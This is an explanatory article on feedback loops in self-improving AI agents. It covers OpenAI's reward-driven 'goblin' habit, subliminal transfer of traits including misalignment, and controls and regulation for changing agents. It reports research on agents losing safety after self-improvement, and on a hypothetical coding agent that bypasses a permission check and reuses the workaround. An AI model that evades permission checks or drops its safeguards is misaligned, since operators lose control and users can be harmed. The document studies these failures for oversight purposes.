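The company inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to other settings. The parallel rise supports this, but another reward that favoured creatures in both settings could produce the same pattern. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test the explanation, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

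The contribution of the reused replies is even less certain. The goblins in the SFT data show that the model had examples to imitate, but not how much those examples strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have reinforced the habit directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could train one copy of the model with the creature examples and one without, using the same rewards for both.

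### Four remedies

OpenAI used four remedies, which act on different parts of the loop.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The setting with two thirds of the mentions | The habit in the weights and in other settings |
| Remove the reward | Later RL | Finished models and existing training data |
| Filter out creature words | Later training data | Habits that no listed word reveals |
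| Add a prompt instruction | GPT-5.5's replies in Codex, immediately | The weights |

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models behind ChatGPT, without retraining the model. An operator who tracked only the total number of mentions could have concluded that the model had lost the habit. The rise in mentions in GPT-5.5 showed that the problem extended beyond one personality.

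Removing the reward takes away the push that made the habit grow. In the simple model above, r₁ then equals r₀, so the push is zero, but p stays where it was. A new model trained on the old replies can still pick up the habit, so OpenAI also filtered the training data.

Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had noticed the goblins in November but found the cause only after GPT-5.4's release, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a data centre to a training run for months and have little influence over it once it starts. They may therefore not discover an unwanted habit until months later.

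OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the agent's prompt and included it twice. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction only suppresses the habit, so users who want the creatures back can remove the instruction with a command that OpenAI later published.

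The filter has to catch mentions of raccoons as well as goblins, while keeping ordinary answers about frogs. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the filter or the removal of the reward worked in later models.

A program can search for the word "goblin", but the lamp shop's date mistake is harder to find because a wrong refusal uses the same polite words as a correct one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

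A filter that removes every visible sign of a trait from training data may not stop a model from learning it. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output appears unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it generate data such as number sequences. They filtered out references to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on what was left. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. In another experiment, a teacher model that had learned to misbehave across many topics passed this on through its number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

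Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the weights that teacher and student share. The owl preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a direction similar to the teacher's, which can also affect its answers about animals.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to customer service than number sequences are. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a second filter removed words associated with the animal. The team then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

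The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been due to chance. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults to dolphins, although a reviewer who read only those paraphrases would expect it to fall.

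### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is a reliable way for traits to spread. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that addition. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

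The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In one test, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) partly contradict this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer in Pythia-160M, a small model, even when they trained all its weights. They also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin by comparing versions of Pythia with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They counted a run as a clear success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than did any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

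| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear success | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared base, but it is far stronger with one. These models have only 160 million parameters and were not trained as assistants, so the figures may not apply to a commercial agent.

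A data flywheel usually trains successive versions of one model, and transfer is strongest in that case. Traces from exactly the same model under the same prompt carry no new trait. The risk arises when the agent that produced the traces differed from the one being trained. Suppose the lamp shop uses a temporary prompt to discourage refunds over Christmas, then drops the prompt and trains the agent on that season's conversations about delivery times, leaving out every conversation about refunds. The experiments suggest that some reluctance to pay refunds could still pass into the weights, though none of them tested a support agent.

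### When the student writes its own training text

Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text while a biased teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, which left no teacher-written text to filter. Preferences transferred more consistently and with less training than through number sequences. When the team used only the teacher's most probable tokens, transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 of them. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

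Keeta's CARE uses a similar calculation, but its teacher is a copy of the student, so any unwanted influence would probably have to come from the note that only the teacher sees.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student received only scores, much as OpenAI's models did from the Nerdy reward. The students were small models, with one to two billion parameters, that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge built from the same base model, with a hidden preference for one animal, scored the lists. Training on those scores moved the student towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals.

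These effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 combinations the student's actual choice of animal did not measurably change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when they used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers showed those tendencies too.

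### Looking beyond the words

Testing the new model for the old model's habit can also miss a related trait that the student may have acquired instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers that preferred particular shades of red. When the teacher preferred vermilion, its students showed larger gains for red and scarlet than for vermilion, so a developer who tested only for vermilion would have underestimated the change.

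*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies penalising a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty must still let the model learn what the training is meant to teach. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

Such a test is useful but may not predict how much will transfer. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on much less of the preference. An operator would therefore need to examine the generating model's training data as well as its behaviour.

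## Which checks each level of change needs

An engineer can read a new line in a prompt and delete it a minute later, but nobody can read a habit in the weights. The four levels of change therefore need different checks. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a rough formula for how hard each level is to oversee, which is its governance load:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05).

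All four quantities run from 0 to 1. Influence is how strongly the level affects later behaviour, reversibility is how easily an operator can undo a change, and observability is how easily people can inspect it. The 0.05 only keeps the result finite when observability is close to zero.

| Level | Rate of change | Influence | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
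| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

*Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. The prompt row refers to text in which an agent describes its own role.*

The prompt changes most often but needs the least checking, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. People can also read a memory entry, but they can't tell how strongly it will affect a future conversation. Weights change rarely, but they affect everything the agent does, and people can check them only by observing its behaviour.

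The reversibility of 0.10 for weights looks too low at first, because an operator who has saved the old weights can restore them exactly, which suggests a value close to 1. A value of 0.95 would reduce the load for weights from 0.90 to 0.05, far below that of memory. If Tallam's other values stay the same, weights have a higher load than memory only when their reversibility is below about 0.39.

A low value makes sense if it also covers what the weights have produced. Suppose the lamp shop releases a bad model in April and restores March's weights in May. Restoring the weights doesn't remove the April model's refusals from the trace store, and the agent may still retrieve some of them from memory. It also doesn't correct any other model that the shop has trained on those refusals, which may have learned the same mistake.

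Tallam's framework has no separate level for the harness. Harness code is about as easy to read and restore as a prompt, but a faulty payment tool can send out money that the shop never gets back.

### What a restored prompt leaves behind

Tallam also tested how much of a change survives when an operator restores only the prompt. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, was originally prompted to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced this prompt with one for concise, decisive answers, and the agent stored memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original prompt but left the memories in place.

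GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 with the new prompt and memories, and 5.4 after the old prompt was restored. So 3.4 points of the 5.0-point increase remained, or 68%.

This was a small experiment, with five tasks, one family of models and a single judge. It also had no comparison agent that met the same users under the original prompt. The users' preferences alone might have made such an agent more decisive too.

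A second pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far each answer's meaning was from the original agent's. Nearly 80% of the distance remained after the old prompt was restored. But the memories here were 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, so any extra text in the input might have had a similar effect. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of leftover memory from that of extra text, because no condition both restored the prompt and cleared the memory.

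Under either explanation, an operator who restores a prompt should rerun the tests with the memory that the agent will actually use.

### Controls for the lamp shop

The table lists controls that the shop could use at each level. Experiments have tested some of these controls, mainly case-by-case comparisons and replays of old cases. The others are recommendations.

| | Prompt | Memory | Harness | Weights |
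|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | An engineer or a model | The agent or another model | An engineer or a coding model | The training team |
| Who approves | The owner of the refund policy | A program that the agent can't edit, and a person for rules that affect all customers | An engineer who didn't write the change | The person responsible for the whole agent |
| Evidence | A confirmed mistake that better wording could fix | An outcome checked against the policy and records | A fault that engineers can reproduce | Many confirmed mistakes by the model itself |
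| Tests | Old cases, compared one by one | Replays of failed cases and of cases that worked | Software tests, permission checks and old cases | Old cases, rare cases, unrelated skills and safety |
| Release | A small share of customers for a day | On trial first, then permanent | Beside the old tool, without acting | A small share of customers until late complaints arrive |
| Log | Text, reason and test results | Source trace and every run that used the entry | Code, permissions and tool versions | Training data, parent model and settings |
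| Rollback | Old text, and a review of memories written under the new one | The entry, its copies and any lessons drawn from it | Old code, and corrected records and payments | Old weights, and a review of the data and models that the new ones produced |

### Prompts: compare case by case

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) manages changes to an agent the way software companies manage releases. In each round, a model proposes one candidate, which may change the prompt, the code or the tools. The candidate replaces the current version only if it passes a gate.

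Before that, a second model, the critic, describes what went wrong in the current version's runs. It sees the traces, the grading criteria and any automatic test results, but not the agent's prompt or code, so it can't excuse a failure by pointing to what the prompt was meant to do. It doesn't suggest repairs. Diagnostic scripts then count the most common kinds of failure, and the next candidate targets those.

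The gate compares the two versions on each case and counts how many cases the candidate fixes and how many it breaks. In round 3 on a tool-use benchmark, the candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28. The gate rejected the candidate, even though it would have raised the average score.

Zhang tested the parts of this system on web-browsing tasks:

| Set-up | New tasks solved | Working cases broken | Bad releases |
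|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.2% | 3.1% | 0 |
| No gate | 35.0% | 14.8% | 4 |
| Critic sees the prompt and code | 32.5% | 6.7% | 0 |

The gate kept working cases from breaking, but it did not raise the share of new tasks solved. Part of its advantage is a matter of definition, because Zhang counts a release as bad if it breaks more than a set number of working cases, and the gate is designed to stop that kind of change.

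Small losses can still add up. On the tool-use benchmark, the gate accepted eight candidates, each of which broke two to five working cases, for a total of 25. Later versions may have repaired some of them. The accumulated regressions in *HarnessX* suggest that the shop should also compare each candidate with the first version and the best earlier one.

A program makes the final decision in Zhang's experiments. For the lamp shop, a person who knows the refund policy should also read the new wording, because the test cases may not include the situation where it goes wrong. The shop could then give the new prompt to 5% of customers for a day. Zhang's tests did not include live customers, so they don't show how large or long such a trial should be.

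Zhang's system also saves every proposed change, diagnosis and list of cases fixed or broken. If customers complain in June, the shop can find which May edit first affected late parcels and what its reviewers knew at the time.

### Memory: let the agent propose but not approve

An agent may write dozens of memory entries a day, too many for a person to approve. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent can write rules for itself, but a separate program decides whether to keep them. The agent has no tool that can edit this program, its test cases or its records.

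1. A monitor follows the agent's scores during a task and flags a stall or a drop.
2. The agent reads the flagged trace and writes a rule, which takes effect on trial.
3. The program replays up to three similar failures with the rule in force, along with up to two protected sessions, in which at least part of the work had gone well.
4. The rule becomes permanent if its target score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

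The team ran this system on three benchmarks with four models. Based on replays, the system accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 fixed nothing, while 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted those 211 too, and they would have made up a third of the 631 rules it let through.

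The true share could be higher, because two protected sessions can't reveal most side effects. It could also be lower, because agents vary from run to run and a fall in any one of several scores was enough for rejection, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

When a replay is impossible, the program instead checks whether the failure recurs in the next three sessions. This test is much weaker because it doesn't check whether anything else got worse. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a replay would have meant rebuilding the whole environment, the program rejected no rules.

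Agents with the system scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The team did not test an agent that kept all its rules without a gate, so the benefit of the gate itself is unknown. The system also raised total costs by 72% and made tasks take between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

Rules that passed their checks individually could still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The agent began 1.7 points ahead of the version without rules and ended 1.6 points behind. A further check that replayed stored failures with all the rules active did not catch this, because the loss was small and spread over many tasks. An operator could limit the number of active rules, or regularly run the agent with an empty memory on a sample of cases and compare the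 results.

A useful entry can also be too broad. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorise its use elsewhere. If a customer of the lamp shop prefers store credit to a refund, the agent can store this as a fact about that customer, but it would be wrong as a rule for everyone. The survey recommends recording each entry's source and permitted use when the agent saves it. In one benchmark in the survey, attaching the source as text reduced forbidden actions but did not eliminate them, so software should also enforce the permitted use, for example by retrieving the store-credit entry only in that customer's conversations.

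### Harness: test the code and limit what it can do

Ordinary software tests work well for a tool that calculates refund dates. Engineers can check it at 30 and 31 days, with late parcels, and with a missing delivery date. They can also run it beside the old method for a week, acting only on the old method's dates, and then examine every case where the two results differ.

Models are less reliable when they write or choose tools themselves. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second could expose a weakness in the tool or in how the agent used it, for example by including an archive that might overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because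 the agent skipped a necessary check even though the tool was sound.

The team also hid malicious code in popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Instructing it to assess each project's safety first raised its refusal rate, but only to 69%.

A model's own review is therefore not enough. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a new tool for known weaknesses before the agent can reuse it, then checking it again when the agent uses it for a different purpose. They did not test this procedure. Engineers should also review tools in combination. For example, a tool that reads customers' addresses and a tool that sends email may each be safe alone, but together they can leak data.

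Strict permissions limit the damage when a review misses a problem. During a trial, the lamp shop could cap the number and value of refunds that a new tool can issue, because restoring the old code won't bring the money back. Neither the agent nor the model that improves it should be able to change these limits or the tests.

### Weights: test the whole agent

Training on refund conversations can change how an agent handles warranties, so tests of a new model have to cover more than the mistake it was meant to fix. The rule for promoting a model also needs a separate limit for each kind of loss. Keeta's promotion rule doesn't have these separate limits.

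Chen and colleagues recommend several further controls in their safety survey:

- a registry of every model and adapter (a small set of trained weights added to a model), with a record of the data behind it
- a review of how the new model's behaviour differs from the old one's
- safety tests on a small release before the full one
- restrictions on the tasks for which the operator may use the new model
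- a saved version to return to, and tests for effects that remain after the return

These are proposals for managing a model in use, and the survey reports no trial of the whole set. They do address failures seen in other cases. With a registry, the lamp shop could see which models were trained on April's refusals, and a review of differences might reveal a habit that no test was designed to find.

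The length of a small release should depend on how long mistakes take to surface. If customers usually dispute a refusal within three weeks, a two-day trial will miss most of the disputes. Tallam similarly recommends setting the pace of review by the deepest level that is changing. A shop that retrains every night but reviews its models every month could build 30 versions on a mistake before the next review.

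The shop should save the prompt, memory and tools along with each set of weights. A prompt that engineers tuned for the April model may contain instructions that work badly with the March model, so restoring the weights alone can create an untested combination. Companies in some industries also have legal duties when they change a model.

### Finding and removing what a bad change produced

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that gets around a permission check and completes its task. If the agent stores the workaround as a skill, it can reuse it in later runs. A model trained on those runs may learn the same shortcut, even if an operator has since deleted the skill. The example is hypothetical, but Chen and colleagues' survey includes an attack in which a skill remained after the record it came from was deleted.

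Removing such effects requires provenance, a record of which model, prompt and data produced each item and what others later built from it. Suppose the lamp shop finds that a lesson from 1 June told its agent to count from the order date. The shop could proceed as follows:

1. Block the lesson, so that the agent stops using it.
2. List every conversation that had the lesson in its input.
3. Find the memories, lessons and training sets that drew on those conversations.
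4. Check the affected refund decisions against the policy, and contact customers whom the agent wrongly refused.
5. Retrain any affected model, starting from the last version that predates the lesson and using corrected data.
6. Test the result on late parcels, let the loop run for several rounds, and test again.

The first step is enough to stop the visible mistake, so an operator may be inclined to skip the rest. Chen and colleagues found that most defences they reviewed prevent or block bad updates. They found little evidence on repairing the items derived from an update, or on whether a problem returns once the agent resumes learning, so steps 3 to 6 are mostly untested.

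In a flywheel, the list of affected items also grows quickly. If the shop trained its July model on even one of the bad conversations, every July conversation traces back to the lesson. Deleting them all would discard thousands of correct replies. The shop could review only the decisions where the order date and delivery date lead to different results, and keep the rest. This may miss side effects on other topics, so the retrained model still needs the full set of tests.

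Two models can make the same mistake because a policy is ambiguous, without one having inherited it from the other. In that case, removing the June lesson won't help. Gong and colleagues note that showing inheritance requires both provenance and separate tests of the later models. The shop could retrain the model with and without the suspect conversations and compare how the two versions handle late parcels.

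A period without errors doesn't prove that a repair worked. If no parcel arrives late for a month, even an unrepaired agent will make no date mistakes.

### Why useless changes eventually pass

A change can also pass a gate by chance. Suppose each useless change has a 5% chance of passing. If an automated loop proposes 20 of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

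Checking the results early adds to the problem. An operator who checks after every ten cases, and accepts the change as soon as it appears to help, has several chances to accept a change that only looks better by luck.

In July 2026, Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, described a gate designed to prevent both errors. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a margin of error that stays valid however often the operator looks. It also divides a fixed error budget among all the changes that the loop will ever test. With a total budget of 5%, the k-th test may have an error chance of at most

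5% ÷ (3.39 × k × [ln(k + 1)]²).

These allowances add up to 5% even if the loop never stops, so each new change has to meet a stricter standard than the one before. If a change is useless, each case whose result it alters is equally likely to get better or worse, so the chance that m such cases all get better is 1 in 2ᵐ.

| Change tested | Error allowance | Cases it must fix if it breaks none |
|---|---|---|
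| Any, with a fixed 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 1st | 3.1% | 6 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 8 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 12 |
| 20th | 0.008% | 14 |

*This calculation uses a simpler test than Sengupta's.*

A team with several hundred test cases could find 14 clean fixes for a major repair, but probably not for a small one. It can save its budget by testing fewer, better-justified changes or by combining several small repairs into one.

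Each decision produces a certificate, a log entry that records the verdict and how much of the error budget was used. Sengupta takes the underlying statistics from published proofs but leaves open whether the guarantee holds when an agent influences the data used to test it. The gate also accepts a change if the lower end of its estimated effect is no worse than a small permitted loss. Such losses can add up over successive changes, so the gate also needs a comparison with older versions.

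The results provide little evidence about how well the gate works. Sengupta tested a larger system of up to ten methods on 52 software bugs. It raised the number of bugs fixed from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5 and from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2. However, Sengupta switched off the gate for harness edits in these runs because it took too long. When run alone, the gate accepted no edits.

That run still fixed 36 bugs, more than the full system, even though its agent was effectively the same as the one that had fixed 29. That seven-bug difference is larger than the full system's gain of five. Each result comes from a single run, so the gain could be due to chance.

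An error budget protects against changes that pass by luck, but it doesn't stop a loop from overfitting to its own test. In Zhang's web-browsing experiment, the final agent solved 78.5% of the tasks that the loop had used but only 34.2% of new ones. An operator should regularly add recent cases to the gate and keep a separate set that the loop never uses. The log should also include rejected changes, because judging a change that passed requires knowing how many others failed.

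### When scores rise and safety falls

A gate that measures only task completion can accept an agent that has become more willing to do harm. Shao and colleagues measured this in September 2025 by giving agents harmful requests before and after the agents had improved themselves on ordinary tasks.

| Route | What the agent learned from | Measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
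| Weights | Coding tasks it invented | Harmful requests handled safely | over 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Strategies from fixing software bugs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harness | Search for a better workflow on coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

*Each row uses a different model, so the rows don't show which route is the most dangerous.*

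The workflow generated three answers and combined them or chose the best, and nothing in it looked harmful. But the choice favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The training data in the weights experiment also contained no openly harmful material. Shao and colleagues did not test prompt rewriting as a separate route, although the memory experiment comes close because it placed written strategies in the model's input.

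The remedies were extra safety training for the weights, an instruction for the agent to treat memories only as references, and a safety instruction for the step that chose among answers. Each improved safety, but none restored it to its original level.

The losses also developed at different speeds. Safety fell gradually over 200 steps of weight training. A simulated service agent that came to link refunds with good ratings behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then changed abruptly after one unreasonable refund earned a high rating. An operator who tests a growing memory only once a month could miss such a change for weeks.

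*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models. The researchers gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. With these memories, the models carried out more of the harmful tasks in all 21 combinations of model and test. On one set of browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

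The content of the memories caused most of this increase. In a second experiment on the same browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful tasks with memories, but 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The memories gave examples of how to get things done but none of when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe.

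Part of the increase comes from greater ability rather than less caution. Before it had memories, an agent sometimes failed at a harmful task only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. Zhao and colleagues attribute 18–39% of the newly unsafe household cases to memories that corrected the format. A safety test should therefore record whether the agent refused or tried and failed, because an agent that tried may succeed after the next update.

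Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests. The lamp shop would face the same trade-off if it filled its agent's memory with rejected fraudulent claims. It could test for both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals with pairs of similar cases, such as an honest customer whose lamp arrived broken and a fraudster who sends a photo of someone else's broken lamp. The agent would have to pay the first and refuse the second, and the gate would have a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

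## Legal rules for systems that keep learning after release

A company that keeps changing its agent also has to know when the law treats the changed agent as a new product. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. In the United States, makers of medical devices can get some future changes approved along with the first version.

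### Which agents the EU rules cover, and from when

The AI Act's rules on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it performs a task listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The lamp shop's refund agent meets neither condition, and Keeta's support agent and Cursor's coding agent probably don't either.

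The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
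| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the requirements on feedback loops and logging are not yet binding. The rules on reassessment and on monitoring after release are in parts of the Act that already apply, but they have little effect until the high-risk requirements apply too. The standards for high-risk systems are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as finished, on quality management.

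### Biased outputs and ordinary errors

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

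Suppose a hospital's triage agent underrates the urgency of patients who speak through an interpreter, because nurses write shorter notes about them. If the agent learns from its own past ratings, it will keep underrating these patients. The feedback-loop rule clearly covers this case.

It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that underrates chest pain in all patients equally, because the Act does not define bias. If bias means unfair treatment of a group, only the general rule on errors applies, and that rule doesn't mention learning from past outputs.

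The Act's provisions on data support a broader reading of "bias". One of them, Article 4a, covers biases likely to affect health and safety as well as those that lead to discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Lawmakers added it in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it. On this reading, a consistent mistake about chest pain would count as bias, but random misreadings might not. The distinction matters little for the loop itself, because errors of either kind can spread.

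Article 4a also lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data won't work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Without such data, a hospital might not be able to tell that its agent underrates one ethnic group.

### When a change counts as a new system

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Developers assess most Annex III systems themselves, while an outside body is usually involved for medical devices. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*).

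Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

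Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that writes its own memory fits this description even if its weights never change. A model that engineers retrain, test and release by hand fits less well. Its developer could probably still avoid a new assessment for planned retraining, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any high-risk system. But the developer could also argue that the feedback-loop rule doesn't apply because the model does not "continue to learn". The rule would then not cover a model retrained every month on its own records, even though this kind of loop can amplify errors.

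Agents already on the market stay exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 equates such a change with a substantial modification, but these agents have never had a conformity assessment under the Act in which their developers could have planned the changes. It is therefore unclear whether routine retraining would end the exemption.

### What the logs have to show

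Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months can be too short for an agent with a memory. If a hospital's agent writes a memory entry in January, the entry may still affect decisions in September, after the hospital has deleted the log of the case that led to it.

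The Act also requires developers to document where their training data came from, but it does not expressly require them to list the memories and models that later used a given record.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Hospitals and other users must also monitor a system's performance and tell its developer about risks.

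### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has expressly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each.

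The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the three-part structure of the FDA's 2024 edition. The 2024 text describes the parts as follows:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on the device. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and states whether software or people will make them and whether every device will receive the same version.
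2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can be selling the device illegally.

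The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This is stricter than many of the automatic gates described earlier, but it doesn't include a comparison with the best earlier version. If the plan allows small losses in performance, a device that has improved could slowly decline to its original level and still pass.

Caption Guidance, which guides medical staff as they capture ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a device with a change plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. The conditions in the FDA's public decision summary include a protocol for future changes, which must state how to measure and analyse their effects and which results count as a pass. The protocol must also state how large a change can be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

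### A hospital triage agent under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs, then recommends one of five urgency levels. Engineers edit its prompt every week, the agent adds cases to its memory every day, and the company retrains the model every month. Assume the agent counts as a medical device in both places and needs an outside assessment in the EU.

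| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on new records of the same kind | Suitable for a change plan | Can be planned in the first assessment |
| Prompt edit that only clarifies wording | Company documents it, if the effect on safety is insignificant | No new assessment, if compliance is unaffected |
| Prompt edit that moves an urgency threshold | Possible in a plan that sets the range and the test | Can probably be planned within a stated range |
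| Daily memory entries | Possible, but FDA considers automatic updates case by case | Probably exempt if planned, but the required level of detail is unclear |
| Agent begins sending patients home | New application | New assessment |
| Model from a different supplier | Probably a new application | Probably a new assessment |

*The entries apply the rules to a hypothetical case, and regulators could reach different conclusions.*

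Monthly retraining fits a change plan best, because FDA specifically mentions retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population. The company would still have to explain how it determines the right urgency level for each patient. FDA considers whether a manufacturer uses the best available method to do this, so relying on the agent's own past ratings would be weak. Doctors' later diagnoses would be better, although a doctor who has seen the agent's rating may defer to it.

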